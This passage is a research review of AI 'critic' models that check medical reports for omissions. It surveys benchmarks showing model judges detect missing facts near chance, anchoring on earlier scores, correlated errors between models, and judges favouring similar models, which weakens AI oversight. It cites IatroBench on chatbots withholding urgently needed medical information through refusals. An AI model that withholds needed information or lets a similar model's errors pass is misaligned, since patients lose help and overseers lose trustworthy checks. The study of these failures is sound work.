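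Each description stated the hazard in words, so neither model had to do the difficult part of radiology, recognising a collapsed lung in an image. The critic only had to read the sentence and judge that it described something critical.

The instruction to look for clinically critical omissions made that judgement easier, because all six test findings were clinically critical. Shin argues more broadly that harm tends to come from hazards nobody specified. A critic with this prompt might ignore a small kidney mass that needs follow-up imaging in six months, or a line showing that the scan belongs to another patient. Adding such cases would show how open-ended the review is.

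A test on real scans would settle whether the method works when the critic has to find the hazard itself. In the image experiment, Sonnet mentioned the added star or disc in 91% of the images under the open instruction, and it reported an artificial object in two of the 11 images that had none. A critic that relies on the same ability would miss some findings and raise some false alarms, even with a direct hint about what to look for.

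Shin's pilot on unaltered radiographs showed that real disease is harder to score than a yellow star, so a proper test would need radiologists to establish what each scan contains. The test could use trainees' preliminary reports and senior radiologists' corrections to them, since these would include real omissions.

A hospital could also lose the finding before the critic starts if it gives the critic a written description instead of the scan. A person or model looking only for nodules may have left the pneumothorax out of the description, and no one reading the text could recover it.

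### Replications and later versions

As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the critic test or a response to it. The latest version of Shin's paper, from August, still uses the same 24 texts. Shin has released the code that generates the scenarios, the scripts that query the models and the judges' prompts, so most of the missing text comparisons would need only 24 critic calls each, plus the scoring.

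The closest independent evidence is less encouraging. Fox and colleagues found that model judges performed close to chance at noticing omissions in clinical notes, where the missing fact was one of dozens in a long consultation.

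## Why critics often fail to notice that something is missing

To test whether a critic can find an omission, researchers need reports that lack one known fact and are otherwise complete, but such reports are hard to find. Fox and colleagues began with two public collections of medical consultations, in which clinicians had written a reference note for each transcript. When they had models audit 98 of these notes, every one differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A critic's complaint about such a note may well be correct, so researchers can't count it as a false alarm.

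### Building notes with one known gap

The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts.

1. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each.
2. Three further model calls checked this fact sheet for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript.
3. A model repaired the reference note until it covered the core facts on the sheet. This became the complete version.
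4. A copy of the complete version then received exactly one error. It either lost a fact or gained a false or altered statement.
5. Models from two different families checked the pairs with a newly removed fact, and the researchers discarded those that failed.

The extraction in the first step seems reliable. It recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had already listed by hand for 27 consultations.

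Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the final check. The others usually failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore classifies omissions by how much of the fact remains. In 150 cases the fact is completely gone, in 86 a fragment remains, and in 57 the main statement is gone but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note.

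The evaluation set has 495 pairs from 112 consultations. The flawed version has an omission in 293 pairs and a commission error in 202. Two models graded 151 of the omissions as critical, using a written rubric.

An important weakness of the answer key is that no clinicians outside the research team have confirmed that the missing facts amount to documentation failures. The benchmark measures whether a critic notices that a fact from the transcript is missing from the note, which is a stricter standard than whether the note is good enough to use.

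### Scoring a judge on pairs

Each critic in the main experiment was a single-prompt judge, which reads the transcript and the whole note and returns one verdict or score. The main measure is paired discrimination, or how often the judge scores the flawed note below its complete version. Ties count as half:

paired discrimination = share of pairs ordered correctly + ½ × share of ties

One judge was told to check for missing information and score notes from 0 to 10. It gave the note with a fact removed a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%. Counting ties as half, its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

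This measure makes the judge's task easier than it is in real use, where the judge sees only one note and has to decide whether to flag it without a complete version for comparison. Fox and colleagues therefore also report detection and false-alarm rates on single notes.

### Eight judge designs

The researchers combined three choices to create eight judge designs, all using the same model from OpenAI's GPT family. Some designs checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score. Each design gave either one answer or eight that a program then combined.

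| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
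| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges were good at spotting added or altered content, with results from 0.79 to 0.94. On omissions they ranged from 0.50 to 0.63.

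The lower end of that range slightly understates how well judges can detect omissions, because four of the designs were not told to look for them. A judge that checks only whether the transcript supports each statement should give a note the same verdict after a fact is removed. The four designs that were told to look for omissions scored between 0.54 and 0.63, so the instruction helped only a little.

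The two yes/no designs that checked completeness flagged at least 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the complete notes. Their higher detection rate came mostly from being more likely to flag any note.

A different score cut-off would not have made the other designs work. The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a cut-off, is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen flawed note as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. It ranged from 0.503 to 0.575 across the eight designs.

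### A better prompt and a better model

Two other judges did somewhat better. One used the same GPT-family model with a longer prompt written specifically for omissions, including eight worked examples. It flagged 8.4% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. The other was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran two of the eight designs with unchanged prompts. When it scored notes for support and completeness, it flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with omissions and 0.9% to 3.6% of the complete ones across three runs.

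The practical difference is easier to see in a batch of 200 reports like the one in the first section, of which 40 have a real omission and 160 are sound.

| Judge | Flawed reports flagged, of 40 | Sound reports flagged, of 160 | Share of flags on flawed reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scored design of the eight | 3 | 10 | 24% |
| Best yes/no design of the eight | 17 | 51 | 25% |
| Longer prompt with worked examples | 3 | 4 | 44% |
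| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 3 | 70% |

A reader who picked reports at random would find an omission in 20% of them, so a flag from either of the first two judges provides almost no information. A flag from Gemini is worth following up, but Gemini would miss 32 of the 40 incomplete reports. A clinician who assumed that unflagged reports were complete would therefore be wrong about most of the incomplete ones.

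Gemini was also much better at finding commission errors than omissions, with paired discrimination of 0.96 against 0.68. Models from more than one company therefore have this weakness, although its size depends on the model.

### How far the near-chance result reaches

In the main experiment, the GPT-family judges answered without reasoning first, and their answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match the cost and speed that companies accept when they check every note. Gemini could not run with reasoning switched off, so its better result may come partly from reasoning.

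A further test on a smaller set of 151 pairs supports this. When the GPT-family judge that scored support and completeness once had a large reasoning budget, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. The near-chance figures therefore understate how well a single-prompt judge can do. But the judge also improved on commission errors, and the gap between the two kinds of error did not shrink.

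The constructed notes may also make the task harder than it is in practice, because each flawed note has only one error. When the researchers ran the best of the eight designs on notes from commercial AI scribes, it flagged 29.9% of the 87 notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of 174 notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. This separation was clearer than on the benchmark, but the 87 notes contained 284 verified errors of all kinds, an average of more than three per note. Because the judge returned only a score, flags caused by false statements may often have been counted as detected omissions.

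The researchers also have a commercial interest, since they build evaluation tools at a company called Composo and the paper recommends their own method over the ordinary judges that did badly. In their favour, they published the prompts and the judgements on the benchmark, and one of the poor performers was a judge that Composo uses. That judge scored 0.518 on omissions, but it was prompted not to count omissions as errors.

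Removing the line about omissions from the instructions for Composo's judge did not help. With the line removed, the judge detected 13.1% of omissions. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Telling a critic what to look for is therefore worth doing, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of the omissions.

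### A gap gives the critic nothing to point at

An omission leaves no text for a critic to check. When a note leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned, a critic can still confirm every sentence and correctly conclude that the note is accurate. To find the omission, the critic has to start from the patient's remark in the transcript and look for it in the note.

Fox and colleagues trace this explanation to AbsenceBench, a 2025 non-medical benchmark by Fu and colleagues. Models received both an original document and an edited copy. Their scores for identifying inserted text ranged from 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, on a measure that penalises misses and false positives. Scores for identifying deleted text were 56.9% lower on average.

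Fu and colleagues proposed that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word in a text to other relevant words. Attention can pick up words inserted into a copy, but it has nothing to match where words were deleted. When the researchers tested this idea by putting a visible marker wherever text had been removed, the models recovered much of the lost accuracy. A critic of clinical notes cannot use this fix, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

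The explanation fits the clinical results, but nobody has confirmed it there by looking inside the models. It also needs some adjustment, because the critic has the transcript and can attend to the words about the allergy. But nothing in the note prompts the critic to look for them.

### Noticing an omission and certifying that there is none

Chen and colleagues make a more general argument, which applies to people as well as models. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a list is complete. A perfect adviser can tell the reviewer whether any item the reviewer names belongs on the list, but the reviewer cannot ask about every possible item and has not been told how many there should be.

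Under these conditions, the reviewer can easily find wrong entries by asking about each item on the list, but this doesn't reveal missing entries. Suppose the list gives a patient's medicines as warfarin and metformin, and the adviser confirms both. The reviewer then asks about aspirin and insulin, and is told the patient takes neither. The reviewer would have heard the same answers if the patient also took lithium, so those answers cannot establish that the list is complete.

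A reviewer can notice omissions, and sometimes does. This one might have thought of lithium, asked about it and found that it was missing. But a reviewer that has checked only some of the possibilities cannot certify that no omissions remain. If it knew that the patient takes three medicines, it could tell that one was missing, but not which one.

How much this argument matters for a critic depends on the source. A critic with a three-sentence scan description can compare every sentence with the report, so it could certify the report as complete relative to that source, provided it reads each sentence correctly and judges its importance well. A critic that gives one overall verdict on a report of an hour-long consultation has probably not checked every fact. The argument applies in full when the missing item, such as a question the doctor should have asked, is not in the source at all.

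Chen and colleagues also point out that when a reviewer only removes mistakes, each round makes the list more accurate but adds none of the missing items. Likewise, a critic that only challenges what a report states will never make the report more complete.

### Planted omissions and invented ones

To see what models do when they try to find missing items anyway, the researchers took 240 sets of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They gave a reviewing model a complete set, a set with two wrong words added or a set with two correct words removed, and asked it which words to remove or add. The reviewers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models.

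| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Removed words recovered | Unsupported words added per complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more of the missing words, but it also proposed an average of 5.46 unsupported additions to sets that were already complete. These sets had only three to eight words, so the additions could outnumber the original entries. A few of the additions may have been reasonable, since WordNet lacks some synonyms. Still, anyone using this reviewer would have to sort through many suggestions for every set, including complete ones.

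Synonyms are a matter of judgement, so the researchers repeated the review on their word lists with clear-cut rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was given 15 words, the rule and a proposed list of the words that satisfied the rule. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and recovered 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already correct. Subtracting false alarms leaves a margin of 9 percentage points for omissions (95% interval −1 to 20), compared with 30 for wrong entries.

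This subtraction scores the reviewer strictly, because a recovery counts only if GPT-5.1 names the missing word, while any addition to a correct list counts as a false alarm. GPT-5.1 did find many of the missing words, but it also suggested additions to more than half of the correct lists, so a suggestion is weak evidence that something is missing.

The result matters for critics because GPT-5.1 was given everything it needed. It only had to test 15 words, not think of possible ones. Evidently, omissions can be hard to find even when the source is short.

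### Disagreement over what should have been there

A critic can also fail because it has a different idea of what a complete report contains. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three models and several scoring methods to judge whether chatbot answers to patients' medical questions left out anything important. Excluding one comparison inflated by the scoring method, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using the models' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

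Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often identified different omissions. A second model compared their reasons and found the same main concern in only 24.6% of cases. In one example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the model flagged the lack of a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A system that rewrote the answer to address the model's critique would have left out the clinician's warning.

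These judges had a harder job than a critic with a source, because they saw only the question and the answer and had to know what good advice would include. Their results are weak evidence of whether a model can compare a report with a transcript, but they show why a verdict of "incomplete" alone is not very useful.

Critics sometimes miss omissions because of the rules they use to score responses. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested how often chatbots withhold medical information that a person urgently needs, such as how to come off a sedative safely when the prescription is running out. Claude Opus 4.6, using a detailed protocol written by a physician, found some harm from omission in 551 responses. Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler rubric, rated 477 of those (86.6%) as having none.

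When two physicians scored a sample of 100 responses with the simpler rubric, they agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the missed omissions to the rubric rather than to Gemini. Under that rubric, a refusal counts as nearly harmless if it refers the person to help they can act on. A better model with the same rubric would probably make the same mistake, so a deployer should check how the critic's instructions define an omission before replacing the critic.

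### Reconciling these results with 24 out of 24

Shin's critic found every missing emergency, while the best of the eight clinical judges did barely better than chance. Both results can be right, because the two tasks have little in common even though both use the term "omission".

| | Shin's critic test | Clinical-note benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Short scan description | Transcript of a whole consultation |
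| Facts that matter | A nodule and one emergency | About 25 to 33 core facts on average |
| What the first report leaves out | The only other important finding | One fact from an otherwise complete note |
| Severity of the omission | Critical in every case | Critical in 151 of 293 cases |
| How plainly the item is missing | Description names it, report never mentions it | Part or all of the fact survives elsewhere in the note in 143 of 293 cases |
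| Instruction | Flag critical findings that the report omits | Check support, in half the designs also completeness |
| Answer | Names the finding | One verdict or score |

Perhaps the most important difference is whether the critic has to compare the two texts. A model could pass Shin's test without using the report, by noticing something present in the source. The clinical judges had to notice that something was absent from the note. The flawed and complete notes come from the same transcript, so a judge that looked only at the transcript would treat them alike and score exactly 0.5.

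Critics probably also notice severe omissions more easily, but the clinical data suggest that the effect is modest. The best of the eight judge designs had a paired discrimination of 0.68 on critical omissions and 0.57 on peripheral ones. A critical fact is easy to miss when it is one line in a long consultation, and this judge still passed notes that left out an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin or a positive Murphy's sign, which points to an inflamed gallbladder.

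Whether the fact still appears elsewhere in the note matters slightly more. The same judge scored 0.69 when the fact was completely gone and 0.53 when the note repeated it elsewhere, nearly always under a different heading. Not flagging such a note is reasonable, because someone who reads the whole note will still find the information. Shin's narrow reports contained no such leftover mentions.

The number of facts in the source is the most natural explanation but has the least direct evidence, since Fox and colleagues did not compare short consultations with long ones. The word lists show that a short source can still be difficult, but there the reviewer had to test each word for something like a double letter, and no word stood out. A collapsed lung stands out as soon as a model reads the sentence. Shin's texts were easy in both respects because they were very short and contained an obvious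 danger.

Shin used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the eight clinical designs used a GPT-family model without reasoning. The Gemini result shows how much the choice of model can matter, so some of the difference between the two studies may come from the models or their settings rather than the texts.

This reconciliation is inferred from separate experiments, and no single study has tested it. A direct test would keep Shin's critic and its instruction but add ordinary findings to the scan descriptions a few at a time. One set of reports would omit only the emergency, and a second set would omit nothing. If the explanation is right, the critic should miss more emergencies or raise more false alarms as the descriptions grow, even though the missing finding is just as dangerous. Until someone runs that test, a hospital with long, crowded source documents should expect results closer to those on the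 clinical notes.

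## Whether the reviewer must be a different model

The critic in Shin's 24-case test was a fresh call to a different model, and it saw only the report from the task model's conversation. But it read the report before forming a view of the scan, so it was not independent in the way two doctors are when each examines a patient alone.

These properties fix different problems, and a deployer can have one without the others.

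| Property of the reviewer | What it could fix | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh call to the same model | The effect of the narrow instruction and of the earlier conversation | Anything the model fails to recognise under every instruction |
| Different model | Gaps in the task model's knowledge or judgement | Gaps that both models share |
| No sight of the first report | The pull of the report's topic and conclusions | The comparison with the report, which still needs a further step |

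The choice of reviewer depends on why the task model left out the finding. A fresh call to the same model may be enough when the narrow instruction caused the omission, as it probably did in Shin's 24 cases. A different model is worth using when the task model would miss the finding under any instruction.

### Starting a new session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) argues against the common practice of asking a chatbot to check its work in the same conversation that produced it, because the earlier instructions and reasoning are still in the context and bias the review. Song cites a study of 14 open models that often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

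To test the effect of a new session, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each, always including one omission. The same model then reviewed the texts under four conditions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that were correct.

| Review by the same model | F1 | Planted gaps found |
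|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 27.1% | 20% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 14% |
| New session, with the original prompt | 23.8% | 13% |
| New session, finished text only | 28.6% | 19% |

The review in a new session, given only the finished text, clearly beat a second review in the old session. Its lead over a single review in the old session was small and not statistically significant. Song had dropped one of the three single-review runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have come from the model. With that run included, the lead would have been significant.

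Reviewers found at most a fifth of the gaps in any condition. They had no source to compare the text with, so they could find a gap only by knowing what such a text ought to contain. A critic with a scan description has an easier job. But Song planted the errors, so they were not necessarily things that Claude tends to overlook. A model reviewing its own real omissions may do worse.

### Writing the full answer first

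Another remedy uses one model twice, first to answer freely and then to apply the restriction. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They gave models 40 questions that called for a substantial explanation and added a rule that should hardly matter, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the".

The models followed the rules, but their answers covered much less. In one example, a ban on commas cut a reply by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 685 tokens to 297. Judges who saw the restricted and unrestricted replies side by side rated the restricted ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge. All seven models in the study showed the effect, and the loss was greater for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (35%) than for the 8-billion-parameter one (26%). Ordinary business rules had a similar effect. Telling Alibaba's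 Qwen-2.5-7B to skip the opening pleasantry made its answers 40% less comprehensive.

Shorter answers can still contain everything important, so the researchers also measured how much content was kept. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in three models' unrestricted replies and checked which ones also appeared in the replies written under the rules. On average, 49.8% did. Ten human raters, who did not know which replies were restricted, confirmed that the restricted ones had lost information.

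The second part of the experiment used ten of the questions and two of the rules. The model first answered without the rule, then rewrote its answer to follow the rule while keeping the answer comprehensive. The table gives the length of the replies as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

| Model | Rule in the original prompt | Answer first, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
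| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

The researchers conclude that the models could write full answers under the rules but planned short ones. As evidence, they found that a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything, predicted much of the variation in reply length.

But the recovery figures measure words, and length can be a poor guide to content. In the claim count, replies without bullet points kept 89% of their length but only 58% of their claims. The rewriting prompt also included a request for comprehensiveness that the original prompt lacked, which may account for part of the recovery.

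A hospital could do the same by having the task model first write an open report and then extract the nodule work-up from it. But the extraction would leave out the collapsed lung again, because a request for the nodule alone restricts the content, whereas a ban on commas restricts only the wording. The hospital would also have to keep the open report and make sure that someone or something reads it.

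### Teams of models on medical consultations

A second call to the same model cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. The best evidence on whether a different model can supply it comes from medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Their expanded 2026 version has 100 cases from ten specialties and 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much harm would result from taking or omitting each one.

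Individual models' advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which in this benchmark are failures to recommend something the patient needs. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to find an omission, because comparing the advice with the case description won't reveal an action that isn't written there. A reviewer with different knowledge should therefore be more useful here than in Shin's test.

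Wu and colleagues arranged models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in three kinds of team:

- In self-review, a model revised its own answer.
- In a serial chain, a second model revised the first one's answer.
- In a parallel ensemble, several models answered separately and another combined their answers.

Each later model received the case and everything the earlier models had written. The score was an F1 that gave more weight to errors with more severe consequences.

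Teams of models could beat the best single model, but the gains depended on having a strong model in the final position, and some teams did worse than a single model. To isolate the effect of using a different model, the researchers compared teams of the same size with the same final model. Teams scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when the final model reviewed another model's answer instead of its own. The choice of final model made a bigger difference.

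The first version of the study, from 2025, was more favourable to variety. Teams that mixed models from different organisations outperformed other arrangements, and the best team combined an open model, a proprietary model and a system that looks up medical references. Both versions favour mixed teams, but the 2.6-point figure suggests that a deployer should give a critic's quality priority over its origin.

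A simpler alternative is to prompt the model for complete recommendations. This improved the general-purpose models without any reviewer, but it made the specialised medical systems worse.

### Councils of models in ophthalmology

Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, tested larger teams on 100 written eye cases. Each team had four models from different companies. The models answered separately, then ranked all four anonymized answers. One of the four, acting as chair, read the answers and reviews and wrote the final response. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses against reference answers by ophthalmologists.

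| Council | Correct diagnosis, members' average | Correct diagnosis, council | Harmful responses, members' average | Harmful responses, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship proprietary models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast proprietary models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

These are large improvements over the average member, but a hospital that can identify the best member would use that one alone. GPT-5.2, a member of the council of fast models, gave harmful responses in 9% of cases on its own, compared with 16% for the council. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that the weaker models diluted its answers.

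The councils were also better at removing harmful advice than at filling gaps. The reported percentages imply that harm involving a commission error, with or without an omission, fell from about 17% of individual responses to 6% of council responses. Harm from omissions alone fell only from about 14% to 10%. The researchers suspect that a council settles on advice its members agree on and drops relevant points that only one member raised.

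It is unclear how much the mix of companies contributed, because the study had no council made up of four copies of one model. Each council made nine model calls per case, so some of the benefit may come from the repeated attempts and reviews. The measured benefit also depends on the grader. The open-model council reduced harm by 16.5 percentage points when Claude did the grading, but by 9 when OpenAI's o4-mini did.

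### The chance that both models miss

A critic from another company still fails if it overlooks the same findings as the task model. Let m₁ be the task model's miss rate, m₂ the critic's miss rate when it reads the same sources, and ρ their error correlation, which is 0 if one model's misses are unrelated to the other's. The chance that both miss a finding is

m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that accept the same false claim, and the algebra is the same for missed findings. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

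Suppose each model misses 20% of findings. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of findings. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.16) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points, so both models miss 12% of findings.

| Error correlation | Both models miss | Share of the task model's omissions that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
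| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If the two models' misses had a correlation of 0.5, a critic that appears able to catch four in five omissions would catch only two in five. A deployer who estimated the combined risk by multiplying the two miss rates would understate it by a factor of three.

A critic's accuracy can matter more than how much it differs from the task model. A critic that has a 20% miss rate and whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the task model's leaves 8.2% of findings unreported. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.36, the figure is 6.3%. The more accurate critic is the better choice here, even though its errors are more like the task model's.

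The formula also shows why one model may be enough when the instruction causes the omission. The share of findings that both calls miss can't exceed the share that the more reliable call misses alone. If a narrow instruction makes the task model omit 90% of emergencies, and the same model omits 2% under an open instruction, the two calls together miss at most 2%, however strongly their errors correlate. But if the model misses the same 20% under either instruction, the second call recovers nothing.

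### How similar models' errors are

Researchers have measured how strongly different models' errors correlate in several settings, but none of the studies here measured how often two models overlook the same omission. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs.

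Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets of sentences. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli found that item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

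*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found that errors were less correlated between judges of different families (0.34) than between judges of the same family (0.53). Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar difference but a much smaller benefit. They tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, mainly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal state. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The rate for individual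 pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a deployer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models come from different companies.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

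That 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not an error correlation and doesn't belong in the formula. It is still a bad sign for a critic, since models that reach the same wrong answer probably do so for the same reasons. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company and, after controlling for that, between more accurate models. As models improve and make fewer errors, they may therefore share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

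Even a different type of system may make overlapping errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that score text against a rubric. The errors of the two types were also correlated, including those of a decision model from a second vendor built on a different underlying model.

### Judges that favour similar models

Similarity also affects how leniently one model marks another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, using the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and this held after controlling for the accuracy of the model under review, with correlations of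 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice versions, 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

A reviewer need not favor its own model family to miss that family's errors. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, they marked a wrong answer correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. Omissions probably work similarly. A reviewer that would not itself report a small kidney mass is unlikely to object when the task model leaves it out.

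### Whether the critic should see the first report

Using a different model does not stop the first report from influencing the reviewer. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence of an initial value on later estimates. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

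Model judges can behave similarly. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low score that the researchers had chosen at random but presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it accepted fell by 22 percentage points.

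In a further test on industry data with human labels, an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made and changed about 10% of their correct judgements to the wrong label. In the scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier score reduced the overall effect, though the researchers tried these remedies on only one model and task. The warning helped somewhat on the industry data.

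A nodule report usually contains no score, so these figures do not measure how much it would bias a critic. But even a draft without a score can mislead a reviewer, as the weak programs did in the experiments by Ning and colleagues. A nodule report might also help the critic, if it is so narrow that what it leaves out is obvious.

A critic that never sees the report cannot identify what it lacks. Comparing the report with a fuller text can also make gaps easier to see. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama's replies one at a time, the wording bans studied by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues appeared to reduce quality by only 3.5%. When the same judge saw each restricted reply beside the unrestricted one, it rated the restricted replies 23.4% less comprehensive. The two methods used different scales, which may account for part of the difference, but a judge that sees only the restricted reply has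 no example of what a fuller one would contain.

A deployer can get both benefits by having one call read only the source and list its important findings, and a second call look for each of them in the report. In a similar radiology practice called double reading, two radiologists interpret the same images. Breast screening programmes differ on whether the second reader may know the first one's opinion.

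The ophthalmology councils also began with separate answers, but their chair then merged them into one. Merging is risky when the aim is to recover omissions, because a finding that only one reader noticed can be lost. The second call should therefore pass on every important finding missing from the narrow report, even if no other reader mentioned it.

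## What the extra review costs in money, false alarms and attention

The critic in Shin's 24-case test required one extra model call per report. Shin gives no price, but the texts were so short that each call can hardly have cost more than a cent or two. Fox and colleagues recorded the cost of running each of their judges on a clinical note, assuming one note per consultation.

| Judge | Price per note | What a flag contains |
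|---|---|---|
| One call, score for support only | $0.004 | A score |
| One call, longer prompt with worked examples | $0.005 | A score and free text |
| Eight calls, yes/no on support and completeness | $0.035 | A verdict |
| Evolved prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.028 | A score below 10 |
| Evolved prompt, GPT-family model | $0.046 | A score below 10 |
| Full pipeline | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |

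The last three rows show two further methods from the same study, both of which list the facts in the transcript before checking whether the note contains them. The full pipeline uses separate model calls to list the facts, grade how serious it would be to leave each one out and look for them in the note. The evolved prompt, which an optimisation program wrote, does the listing and checking in one call and returns a score.

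The pipeline costs about ten times as much as the evolved prompt on the same family of models. Grading the severity of each fact accounts for 71% of the pipeline's price, and extracting the facts accounts for another 19%. A provider can share these costs only if it checks several notes from the same consultation, so a clinic that produces one note per visit pays the full price. On the benchmark, sharing the costs brought the price down to $0.14, about three times that of the evolved prompt.

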